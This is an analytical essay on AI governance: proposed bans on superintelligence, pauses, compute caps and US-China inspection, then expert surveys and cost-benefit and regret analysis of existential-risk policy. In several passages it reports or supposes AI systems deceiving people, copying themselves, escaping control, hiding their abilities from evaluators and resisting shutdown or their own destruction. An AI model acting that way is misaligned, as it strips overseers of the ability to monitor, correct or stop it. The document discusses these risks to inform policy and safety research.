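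Neither test is easy to apply. Regulators would need an agreed list of domains, and nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could overpower humanity. The bill therefore also bans what it calls precursor characteristics, which officials can test for much earlier. These include the ability to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. But the rule on deception, if read strictly, might cover models that people already use.

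A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system that met the bill's definition might be able to prevent its own destruction. The ban therefore has to work mainly by stopping people from training such a system.

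Enforcing a ban becomes harder over time. Suppose training a dangerous system costs $100 million today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year as chips and methods improve. After five years it would cost about $400,000. Regulators would have to watch a handful of companies at first, but thousands later. A ban meant to last for decades would need either much more surveillance or limits on the sale of ordinary computing equipment, neither of which a six-month pause requires.

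### The arguments for slowing down

The case for buying time to test models depends on three claims:

1. Companies are improving their models faster than researchers are learning to monitor and control them.
2. Companies would use extra time to close the gap.
3. What they learned would still apply to the more powerful models that came later.

OpenAI supports the first claim, reporting that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki also warns that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Developers have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but they gain less from admitting that those products are getting harder to monitor.

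Anthropic's reassignment of staff is some evidence for the second claim, though a company that chooses to pause will probably use the time better than one that has to. Whether the third claim holds depends on the type of work. Better protection against theft will be useful for any future model. Research on how a model behaves may become outdated. For example, if companies had paused in 2023, six months spent studying GPT-4 might have taught researchers little about today's agents.

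Another argument for a pause is that people who lose control of a superintelligent system may never regain it, whereas a society that waits can still build the system later. This favours waiting if the wait lowers the chance of disaster, but a pause would merely postpone the risk if the same companies took it a year later with no better safeguards.

### The arguments against

Critics argue that a slowdown helps less careful rivals. This would make the world less safe only if the rivals kept developing frontier AI, caught up, and took less care than the companies they replaced. All three are plausible, especially if one country acts alone. But a slower leader also gives its rivals less to copy, as ChinaTalk's estimates suggest.

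Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei said something similar in February. Public statements can't show whether they mean it. If they do, the main obstacle to a pause is that no company can see what the others are doing, which inspections could fix. If they would rather race while their rivals paused, a pause would need penalties as well as inspections.

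A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. Chipmakers would keep producing chips while the pause kept companies from using them for larger training runs. If the computing power available for the biggest run grows fourfold a year, it doubles during a six-month pause and grows sixteenfold during a two-year pause. When the pause ended, developers could skip several intermediate models whose failures might have served as warnings.

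Regulators could reduce this danger by lifting the limit in steps. After the two-year pause in this example, they might let the largest run double every three months. Developers would then take another two years to catch up with the available chips, and could test a model at each step. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out a proposal that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made in March to halt data centre construction. This would stop the unused capacity from building up, but would burden ordinary users of AI much more.

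Some people fear that limits would concentrate control of AI. Licences and charters favour companies that can afford lawyers, and officials who decide which models may exist gain great power over the economy. OpenAI says that competition helps prevent one organisation from gaining too much power, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This concern is a good reason to give companies a right of appeal and to apply the same limits to government projects, but a weaker reason to have no limits, because an unrestricted race could also leave one company or state in control.

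Delay does harm even if nobody gains an advantage from it, because AI might cure diseases and people would die while they waited. As a rough calculation, if Ord's 1-in-10 figure for AI is right, the catastrophe would kill everyone, and a one-year pause lowered its chance from 10% to 9.9%, the pause would save, on average, about 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, so the pause would lead to as many deaths as it prevented if the AI it delayed would have prevented about 13% of a year's deaths.

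Counting future generations strengthens the case for the pause. But if the risk is only 1 in 1,000, the pause would save just 80,000 people, and preventing 0.13% of a year's deaths would outweigh that. Casar points out that his bill would not stop all AI, so some medical research could continue with existing systems.

### Why President Trump refuses

Trump has given three reasons for rejecting limits. In September he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that he would not "stifle growth", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He called AI a race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". He also opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

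The argument from growth applies well to a halt on data centres, but less well to a short pause, since companies could keep selling the models they have. The argument from the race depends on the winner being able to control what it builds, which advocates of a slowdown doubt. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the country could also delay for a few weeks without losing it. His objection to global control applies to a world regulator, but not necessarily to a treaty between two governments. New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's arsenals without putting either under an international authority.

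### What the United States and China would have to check

A treaty would first need a quantity that inspectors could measure. Computing power is the obvious choice, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Each government would declare its data centres, and inspectors would compare the number of chips in them with manufacturers' sales records. They would also need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers, preferably without seeing the model or the customers' data. Finally, they would need access to suspicious sites that no government had declared.

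Small training runs are much easier to hide than large ones. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, or a month on 10,000 chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, 1% of the smuggled chips in China is about 6,600 H100-equivalents. If inspectors missed that many and someone gathered them in one place, they could complete the run in about six weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than 14 months. Two governments could therefore verify compliance with a limit on the very largest models long before they could do so for the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill.

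Even a perfect count of the computing power used in training would miss some progress, because developers can use better methods to get more from the same chips and can improve a finished model without another large training run. The limit on computing power would have to fall over time, or inspectors would have to test the models as well.

Reuters reported in September that the American and Chinese governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The American side also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A reporting channel could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, so it is worth having even if the talks go no further. But it doesn't limit what AI systems either country can train. Representative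 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a much larger step.

### How much confidence each proposal deserves

A temporary pause helps if the main danger is a careless company that joins the pause, but it may do harm if the main danger is one that keeps going. The recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies can stop for weeks and move staff to safety work, but nobody has measured whether the risk fell. A company can restart training at any time, although it may not recover a lost lead. Short pauses for a specific task, such as fixing security before a training run, deserve moderate confidence, but a long pause by one country deserves much less.

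There is more confidence that conditional slowdowns would reduce risk, because they put developers at little disadvantage to their rivals until something goes wrong. They would help if a model gave visible warnings, but would do almost nothing if it hid its abilities. Some of the evidence is easy to collect, since companies can rehearse a shutdown and regulators can time it. An emergency order can also end once the danger has passed. Requiring developers to keep a working shutdown system can be backed with fair confidence if the rule covers models in internal use. Waiting periods still need a trial, and Anthropic's 14-day version will begin to test them.

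The effect of a cap depends almost entirely on the measurement it uses. A cap that tracked dangerous ability and applied to every leading developer would help on most views of how AI could cause a catastrophe. If it tracked the wrong thing, companies would move their effort to whatever it left out, and the public might feel safer than it should. Nobody has tested perplexity as a legal limit. Regulators could easily raise or lower a cap, which would let them correct a mistake but would also let companies lobby for a higher one. There is a good case for publishing comparable measurements now and checking how well they predict dangerous behaviour before making any of them binding.

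A ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk most if everyone obeyed it and the main danger is that nobody can control such a system. If only the United States obeyed, it could leave the technology to a less careful country. There is no evidence from a comparable ban, since treaties on nuclear and biological weapons never had to restrict something so close to ordinary commercial software. Congress could repeal an American ban, but a permanent worldwide ban might count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The 2025 call avoids this problem by naming conditions for lifting the prohibition. A ban of that kind, agreed with China and open to inspection, is easier to defend than a permanent American one, but neither can be backed with confidence for now.

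## Why experts disagree about which policies help

A ban on superintelligence is one of hundreds of proposals for reducing existential risk. An appendix to Ord's *The Precipice* lists about 50 ideas for policy and research, and one public database has 257 policy ideas. Most specialists would back far fewer with any confidence.

More than half of Ord's entries are for research or better estimates. Some of his proposals on biology are precise, such as raising the Biological Weapons Convention's budget from $1.4 million to $80 million and letting it investigate suspected breaches. He thinks AI is the greater danger, but he has only four entries on it, and none is specific enough for a legislator to vote on. They are international collaboration on safety, a look at the options for governance, and two kinds of technical research.

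### How an Oxford group chose three

For the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), six researchers gathered 107 ideas from their own discussions and from workshops with other specialists. They then removed duplicates and any ideas that were too vague, that only one organisation could pursue, or that had little to do with international bodies.

Each member of the team scored the remaining ideas separately, judging how hard an idea would be to carry out, how much good it would do and how much support it already had. The 15 best went forward, along with two that represented kinds of policy the scoring had eliminated. Further study reduced these 17 to six, and discussions with specialists left three recommendations:

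1. Develop rules for research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space.
2. Write and rehearse international plans for severe engineered pandemics.
3. Build international attention to existential risk and support for reducing it.

None of the six finalists dealt specifically with AI. The team gave reasons for dropping other ideas.

| Idea | Why the team dropped it |
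|---|---|
| International agreements on stockpiles | Hard to distribute fairly, and possibly poor value for money |
| Support for whistleblowers | Hard to do responsibly within the existing system |
| Compulsory insurance for risky research on pathogens | Plausible, but a matter for biologists |
| A prize for cheap virus surveillance | The field already had enough money |
| An agreement among journals on dangerous research | Export controls might make it unnecessary |

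The team did not reject any of these five policies on the grounds that the policy would increase existential risk. It said it had not studied the discarded ideas enough to know whether they were good or bad, and that another group would probably have produced a different list. California and Illinois have since passed laws protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. The short list reflects what suited diplomats in 2017, so it is weak evidence of how many policies were safe to support.

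People also disagree about whether the three winners would help. Rules for geoengineering research could let scientists study it safely, but critics fear that the research will weaken efforts to cut emissions. If emissions stayed higher as a result, the world might need a thicker layer of reflective particles, and abruptly stopping geoengineering would be more dangerous. An opponent of geoengineering could support the rules because they would prevent reckless experiments, or oppose them because they would help the research go ahead.

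The Global Priorities Project also warned that one way of building attention, appointing an official to speak for future generations, could backfire. If the official had little power, other departments might ignore the advice and stop thinking about the future themselves. Pandemic exercises have a more encouraging precedent. In 2002, the United States government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen, partly because an exercise had shown how unprepared the country was.

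### The questions beneath the disagreement

Muehlhauser described a deeper disagreement about AI in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced specialists who, like him, were longtermists, meaning they thought that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do today. He found "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because more people had joined the field. He had the impression that pandemic specialists agreed more easily.

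Muehlhauser traced the problem to more basic questions on which the specialists also disagreed:

- Is the risk lower if AI progresses faster or slower?
- Could developers make an AI system that far exceeds people in most fields, using roughly today's methods, and be sure that it shared human values?
- How is AI most likely to cause an existential catastrophe?

A policy can look good or bad depending on the answers. One example is a law that stops companies from publishing their most capable models for anyone to download.

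| Question | Answer that favours the law | Answer that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Is slower progress safer? | Yes, and rivals will advance more slowly if they can't copy the best models | No, because steady progress at many companies gives more warning than a late jump at one |
| Can developers make such systems safe? | No, so each copy is another system that nobody can control | Yes, but only if many outside researchers can study the models |
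| How would a catastrophe come? | A small group uses a downloaded model to build a weapon | One company or government has the only powerful AI, and nobody can resist it |

Two people can agree on two of these three questions and still disagree about the law because they give more weight to the third. Even modest disagreement on each question makes full agreement rare. Suppose 70% of specialists give the same answer to each question, and each person's answers are independent of one another. Two specialists chosen at random would agree on any one question 58% of the time, but on all three only about 20%.

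The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now want frontier AI development to slow down, which few people in the industry were saying in 2021. The two haven't agreed on how to do it.

People can also act without a consensus. *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* (Maas 2022) distinguishes between having a clear plan, getting nearly everyone to adopt the same plan, and making sure that different groups' plans don't ruin each other. Maas suggests that several competing plans might be acceptable, or even better than one, if they don't interfere too badly with each other. Muehlhauser said that his foundation could spend large sums on a goal without expert consensus if its own view was clear enough.

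But efforts to reduce risk can interfere with each other. If one group campaigns for tighter chip controls to keep China behind while another tries to win China's trust for a treaty, each may undo some of the other's work.

### What the surveys asked

Open Philanthropy commissioned the 2022 survey by Rethink Priorities to help with this problem. Respondents rated possible goals and described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could manage very powerful AI and get a good long-term outcome. They also estimated the risk and when such AI would arrive. Comparing these answers could show whether people disagree about a goal because they have different plans. Rethink Priorities gives its summary to people who request it and expects them to follow its policy on sharing the results. This restriction may have made respondents more candid, but it also makes the survey less useful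 in public debate.

A later survey seems to contradict Muehlhauser. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and 51 replied, including Muehlhauser. On average, 85% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices had 98% support, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits.

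In a group this small, 98% means everyone but one person. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in the safety and governance of advanced AI, so the sample probably included few people who thought the subject was overblown. Respondents from AI companies supported the practices more strongly than academics did. The company respondents may have understood the dangers better, or their employers may already have been following many of the practices.

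The questions were also easier to agree on than Muehlhauser's. One practice was to pause development if a company detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People can agree with this whether they think today's models are already that dangerous or that no model will be for fifty years.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, and found two loose clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control, while people in the other expect advanced AI to act as an agent that may resist control.

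| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
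| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

If the same people answered every question, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks. Whether someone thinks a danger deserves concern is therefore a weak predictor of how much regulation they would accept.

These beliefs affect how people judge particular policies, such as a law requiring AI to have an off switch. Someone who thinks we can always turn AI off will expect the switch to work but may see little need for the law. Someone who expects AI to resist being turned off will see the need but doubt that the switch will work. Both might still accept the law because it imposes little burden, but they are much less likely to agree on a ban.

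Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. Among people who knew the research on supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read this research, so the difference doesn't show that reading it changes minds. Field also had respondents read a short article, and their views barely changed, though one article is a weak test.

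About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The survey is therefore better evidence that the two outlooks exist than of how common they are.

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that practical measures and sensible regulation could reduce the worst-case risks. Their judgment supports having rules but doesn't show which rules would help.

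A more useful survey would give experts the text of several actual bills and ask how likely each was to raise the risk, lower it or make no difference. It would then ask them Muehlhauser's three questions. If those who disagreed about a bill also disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen, research on that question might reduce their disagreement. If they gave the same answers to all three questions, the dispute would probably be about the bill's wording or how well the government would enforce it.

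### From good practice to law

All 50 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues are about what AI companies should do, not whether the law should require it. A careful company can judge for itself when a model is dangerous, but a law has to define "dangerous" in advance, and it also applies to companies that will look for ways around the definition.

The table lists some of the practices, ranked by how strongly respondents agreed with them, with a question each would raise if it became law.

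| Practice | Rank out of 50 | What a law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | 3 | What standard auditors apply, and who pays them |
| Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other companies | 10 | What counts as a near miss |
| Pausing development of dangerous models | 16 | Who decides that a model is dangerous, and when the pause ends |
| Registering large training runs with a government | 43 | How large a run must be |
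| Telling a government before release | 46 | Whether officials can stop the release |
| Not releasing models far ahead of all existing ones | 49 | How to measure the gap |

Some practices that involve governments ranked near the bottom, although even these had more support than opposition. Reporting accidents to the state ranked tenth, so hostility to government alone does not explain the low rankings. Respondents may have been less sure what officials would do with advance notice of a new model.

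An expert's support for a law can also depend on which companies it covers. An expert who wants every company in the world to wait for an audit may still oppose a law that delays only American ones, and she could be right on both points.

Agreement on good practice can also strengthen the case for a law. If every company wants to run longer tests but fears losing customers in the meantime, a law can let them all do so together. The survey can't show whether its respondents saw the problem this way. Several of the practices have since become law, including incident reports in California and yearly audits in Illinois, so researchers can now begin to study the effects of requiring them.

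### Whether safe proposals are scarce

Sam Hilton, who had worked on policy in Britain, disputed Muehlhauser's account soon after the 2021 post. He said he had found it fairly easy to identify useful goals. One was to prepare people with influence over AI to make good decisions in a crisis. From this he derived smaller policies, such as clarifying who is responsible when the armed forces buy AI systems. He wrote in another exchange that in two years of policy work he had never run short of AI proposals with little downside.

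Hilton also thought researchers had hardly tried to settle on goals. He had seen them apply few of the methods governments use for long-term planning, such as comparing possible futures or rehearsing decisions in a simulated crisis. Staff at several research organisations had told him nobody was doing this kind of policy research.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but it had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already agree with its conclusions. Specialists had not even agreed on the goal of making government better informed about AI. He added that some objectors simply doubted it would matter much and did not think it would do harm.

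Hilton and Muehlhauser disagree less than they first appear to. Hilton was mainly describing proposals unlikely to do harm, while Muehlhauser needed proposals that would do enough good to justify the money. A proposal to clarify who buys military software, for example, can be safe to support and still achieve almost nothing. Hilton himself thought that British AI policy had very little chance of reducing existential risk.

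Hilton's reply is stronger for other risks. He guessed that AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as biological and unknown dangers, but that British policy could reduce those dangers about six times as easily. On those figures, the same effort would do twice as much good against them as against AI. But if a funder thought AI was 1,000 times as pressing, the same effort would do more than 150 times as much good against AI. Some of the disagreement over which policies to fund is therefore about the relative size of the risks, and would remain even if everyone agreed on what each policy would do.

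Hilton also argued that influencing policy was cheap. He estimated that a parliamentary group concerned with future generations had brought about one policy change for every £35,000 it spent. Whether that is good value depends on what the changes were and whether ministers would have made them anyway.

### A second opinion before release

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in 2025 that specialists already knew enough to support several AI policies firmly. His central proposal would require a company to consult at least one other party before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. That party could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, a lawyer or a safety researcher with legal protection from retaliation.

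The argument is that a chief executive who releases a model early gains profit and prestige, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. A second opinion gives someone with different interests a chance to object. Green-Lowe compared the situation to manufacturers selling cars without seat belts because they had too little reason to make them safer.

He estimated that a fairly strict system would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He weighed this against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but on his other figures the system would pay for itself even if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by only about one in a million each year.

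By the same calculation, a system that raised the chance of disaster by one in a million would do harm equal to its entire yearly cost. The expense therefore matters little, and the policy's value depends almost entirely on whether it lowers the risk. Green-Lowe said that anyone who still doubts that it does should name a specific way it could backfire.

A second opinion could most plausibly do harm by making companies less careful, because they would expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes. If reviewers stopped 30% of the dangerous models that companies wanted to release, companies would have to propose about 43% more of them to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. If reviewers stopped only 5%, an increase of a little over 5% would be enough. A second opinion is therefore a safe policy if the reviewer is competent and can delay a release, but a doubtful one if the review is a formality.

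Green-Lowe also considered the objection that regulation would drive developers abroad. He answered that they already put up with high rents and taxes to stay in places like Silicon Valley, and that legislators could soften a rule if a company credibly threatened to leave. This answer is persuasive for a cheap review but less so for expensive rules. Even a company that stayed in the United States could fall behind foreign rivals.

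A review before release, like the AI Kill Switch Act, would miss accidents during internal testing. Requiring a second opinion before internal use as well would add more reviews and delay.

Green-Lowe's argument is strongest for this kind of modest check, but he claimed that any of a wide range of AI rules would be better than none. The danger of advanced AI is a good reason to look for rules that reduce it, but it isn't evidence that a particular rule will. Chip controls and a long pause by one country are both responses to that danger, and informed people can explain how either might make it worse.

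## Choosing policies when the size of the risk is unknown

Green-Lowe had to assume the 0.1% figure central to his calculation, and anyone who estimates the value of one of these policies has to make a similar assumption. Estimates of the risks from AI and engineered pandemics differ so much that the same policy can look well worth its cost under one estimate and a waste of money under another.

### Why ordinary evidence is missing

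No existential catastrophe has happened. Near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis are few, and historians can't say how close each one came. As with the Nunn-Lugar programme, years without a disaster are only weak evidence that a policy works. Suppose a treaty cuts the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would take about 3,000 years without nuclear war to produce 20-to-1 evidence that the treaty works rather than does nothing.

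Researchers can study some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deceiving people or copying itself. They judge loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the warning signs came from artificial tests of models that newer ones have since surpassed. Better evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape might let it escape.

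### What 272 experts believe

Another way to estimate a risk is to ask people who study it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

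The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. If companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the experts still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
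| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Races between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the study's definition of catastrophe falls far short of extinction. It includes events that cause a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or severe enough damage to something like democracy or privacy. Covid-19 cost Britain alone several times the $100 billion threshold in 2020. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Some of the gap arises because AI specialists usually give higher figures than professional forecasters, and the groups had different mixes of the two, but much of it must come from the definition.

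The percentages are also the experts' beliefs, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% isn't the measured effect of any policy. The experts had only a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so one may have imagined voluntary tests and another a licensing system. The largest falls were among the risks that started highest and so had the most room to fall. A legislator could use the results to decide which dangers to look into first, but not to choose a law.

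### What a standard cost-benefit test finds

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they regulate cars and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century. The total risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an American is about ten times as likely to die in such a catastrophe over the next decade as in a car accident.

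They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on a package of measures. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. Their cautious calculation goes as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points.
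2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an average of 181,500 lives.
4. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The lives are therefore worth $1.27 trillion.
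5. The benefits arrive later than the costs, so the calculation discounts them by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

Counting only benefits to Americans, the package's benefits exceed its cost by $246 billion. About 80% of the life-years it saves would go to Americans already alive, and the benefit to them alone would cover the cost. When Shulman and Thornley use the values they consider most realistic (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

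The first step is a judgement, and the steps after it are routine. They defend this judgement by imagining many possible worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but no experiment supports the claim.

The table tests their more realistic version. It divides the risk by 10 and by 100, assuming the package still removes the same share of it, and adds a chance that the package raises the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it. Each entry is the benefit per dollar spent.

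| Chance that the package backfires | Their estimate of the risk | A tenth of it | A hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| 10% | $16 | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 25% | $10 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| 45% | $2 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −$4 | −$0.40 | −$0.04 |

The cautious version has a much smaller margin. It returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent, so it would return less than it costs if the risk were a tenth as large or if there were a 20% chance of backfiring.

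The inputs that economists usually argue about matter less than the size of the risk. Moving from the lowest official value of a life to the highest, $16.5 million, multiplies the benefit by 2.4, and cutting the discount rate from 7% to 3% multiplies it by about 1.5. An estimate of the risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. But whether the policy helps or backfires matters most, as it did for Muehlhauser's grant. If a policy is as likely to backfire as to help, a larger risk doesn't strengthen the case for it, and if it is more likely to backfire, a larger risk increases the expected harm.

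Most of this package probably has little chance of backfiring. It is hard to see how better masks would cause a pandemic, though Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the nuclear measures. About $300 billion of the itemised cost goes on biological threats and only about $10 billion on AI, even though AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their starting estimate. Their calculation is therefore a good argument for pandemic defences and AI safety research, but it is not enough to decide whether to support chip controls or a long pause, which belong much further down the table.

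The pandemic measures can also be justified without guessing about unprecedented events. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and one estimate puts Covid's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. But preventing one such pandemic in five is a demanding target. If the measures prevented only one in ten, they would also have to reduce the risk of something worse to justify the rest of their cost.

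A calculation like this can be useful even to someone who doesn't trust the 17%. With Shulman and Thornley's more realistic values, the whole package breaks even when the total risk is just under 1% a century. A government then only needs to judge whether the risk is above that level, which is easier than estimating how large it is.

### Whether to use the probabilities at all

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records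 of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament where participants spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median professional forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

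A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show she was the worse forecaster.

They object partly on democratic grounds. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a risk estimate that reasonable people can reject is not enough. They reject restrictions on AI development and want policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", a test that planning laws would easily pass.

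The test judges every policy by the lowest estimate of the risk. A burdensome restriction can never pass, because it would achieve almost nothing if the risk were negligible. The test therefore rules out the measures that would be needed most if the risk is high. Suppose the true risk is 10%, a set of harmless measures would remove a twentieth of it, and a strict limit would remove half. A government that followed the test would adopt only the harmless measures and leave the risk at 9.5%, when the strict limit would have reduced it to 5%.

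Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI are likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this. Their better argument is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is reasonable for an expensive or permanent restriction. But careful researchers may never be able to provide firm evidence, even if the danger were real, for the reason Uuk and colleagues give. It makes more sense to require less evidence for policies that are cheap and easy to reverse, and more for those that aren't.

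### Comparing policies by regret

Robust decision making is a way to choose without first agreeing on the probabilities. Analysts test a policy against many possible futures, find those in which it does badly, and revise it. One common measure is regret, which is how much less a policy achieves, on a given view of the world, than the best available policy would. A cautious decision-maker can choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

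All the figures in this example are illustrative. Each cell gives a policy's net benefit in arbitrary units, with its regret in brackets.

| Policy | Risk is negligible | Risk is moderate | Risk is high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light measures, such as planning and incident reports | 2 (0) | 10 (20) | 20 (80) | 80 |
| Light measures, plus limits that begin at a danger sign | −3 (5) | 25 (5) | 70 (30) | 30 |
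| Strict limits now | −40 (42) | 30 (0) | 100 (0) | 42 |

The second policy has the smallest maximum regret because it never does very badly, though it isn't the best on any of the three views. It would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which uses only the first column, because it has a small downside when there is no danger. Someone sure that the risk is high would choose strict limits.

The method still depends on judgements. The second policy scores 70 in the high-risk column only if a danger sign appears in time. If an AI system hid its abilities and the score fell to 30, the policy's largest regret would be 70, and strict limits would become the better choice. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for strategic deception by AI as weakly plausible, so that possibility can't be dismissed. Someone could also add a fourth view, in which strict limits let a careless rival take the lead and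 leave the world 100 units worse off, which would raise the largest regret for strict limits to about 100. Because the method ignores how likely each view is, people have to agree on which views are serious enough to include.

They also have to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. If averting one is worth ten times as much, the scores in the high-risk column become 200, 700 and 1,000. The second policy's largest regret rises to 300, while the largest regret for strict limits stays at 42. Someone who thinks human survival has almost unlimited value will therefore choose whatever works best if the risk is high, however great its drawbacks.

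### How much a lower risk is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that reducing existential risk has such enormous value. People who think it does often also believe that the risk is high, and in *High risk, low reward* he argues that these beliefs don't fit together well. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it will probably not last long even if it survives this one, so there is less future to save.

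His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value and that the chance of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. This comes to 4 centuries if *r* is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a tenth but doesn't change the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, the policy removes 2 percentage points. Surviving this century is worth 5 centuries (this one and the 4 expected after it), so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 centuries. If the risk is 2% per century, the policy removes only 0.2 points, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1 centuries, and the policy is worth the same even though the risk is ten times lower.

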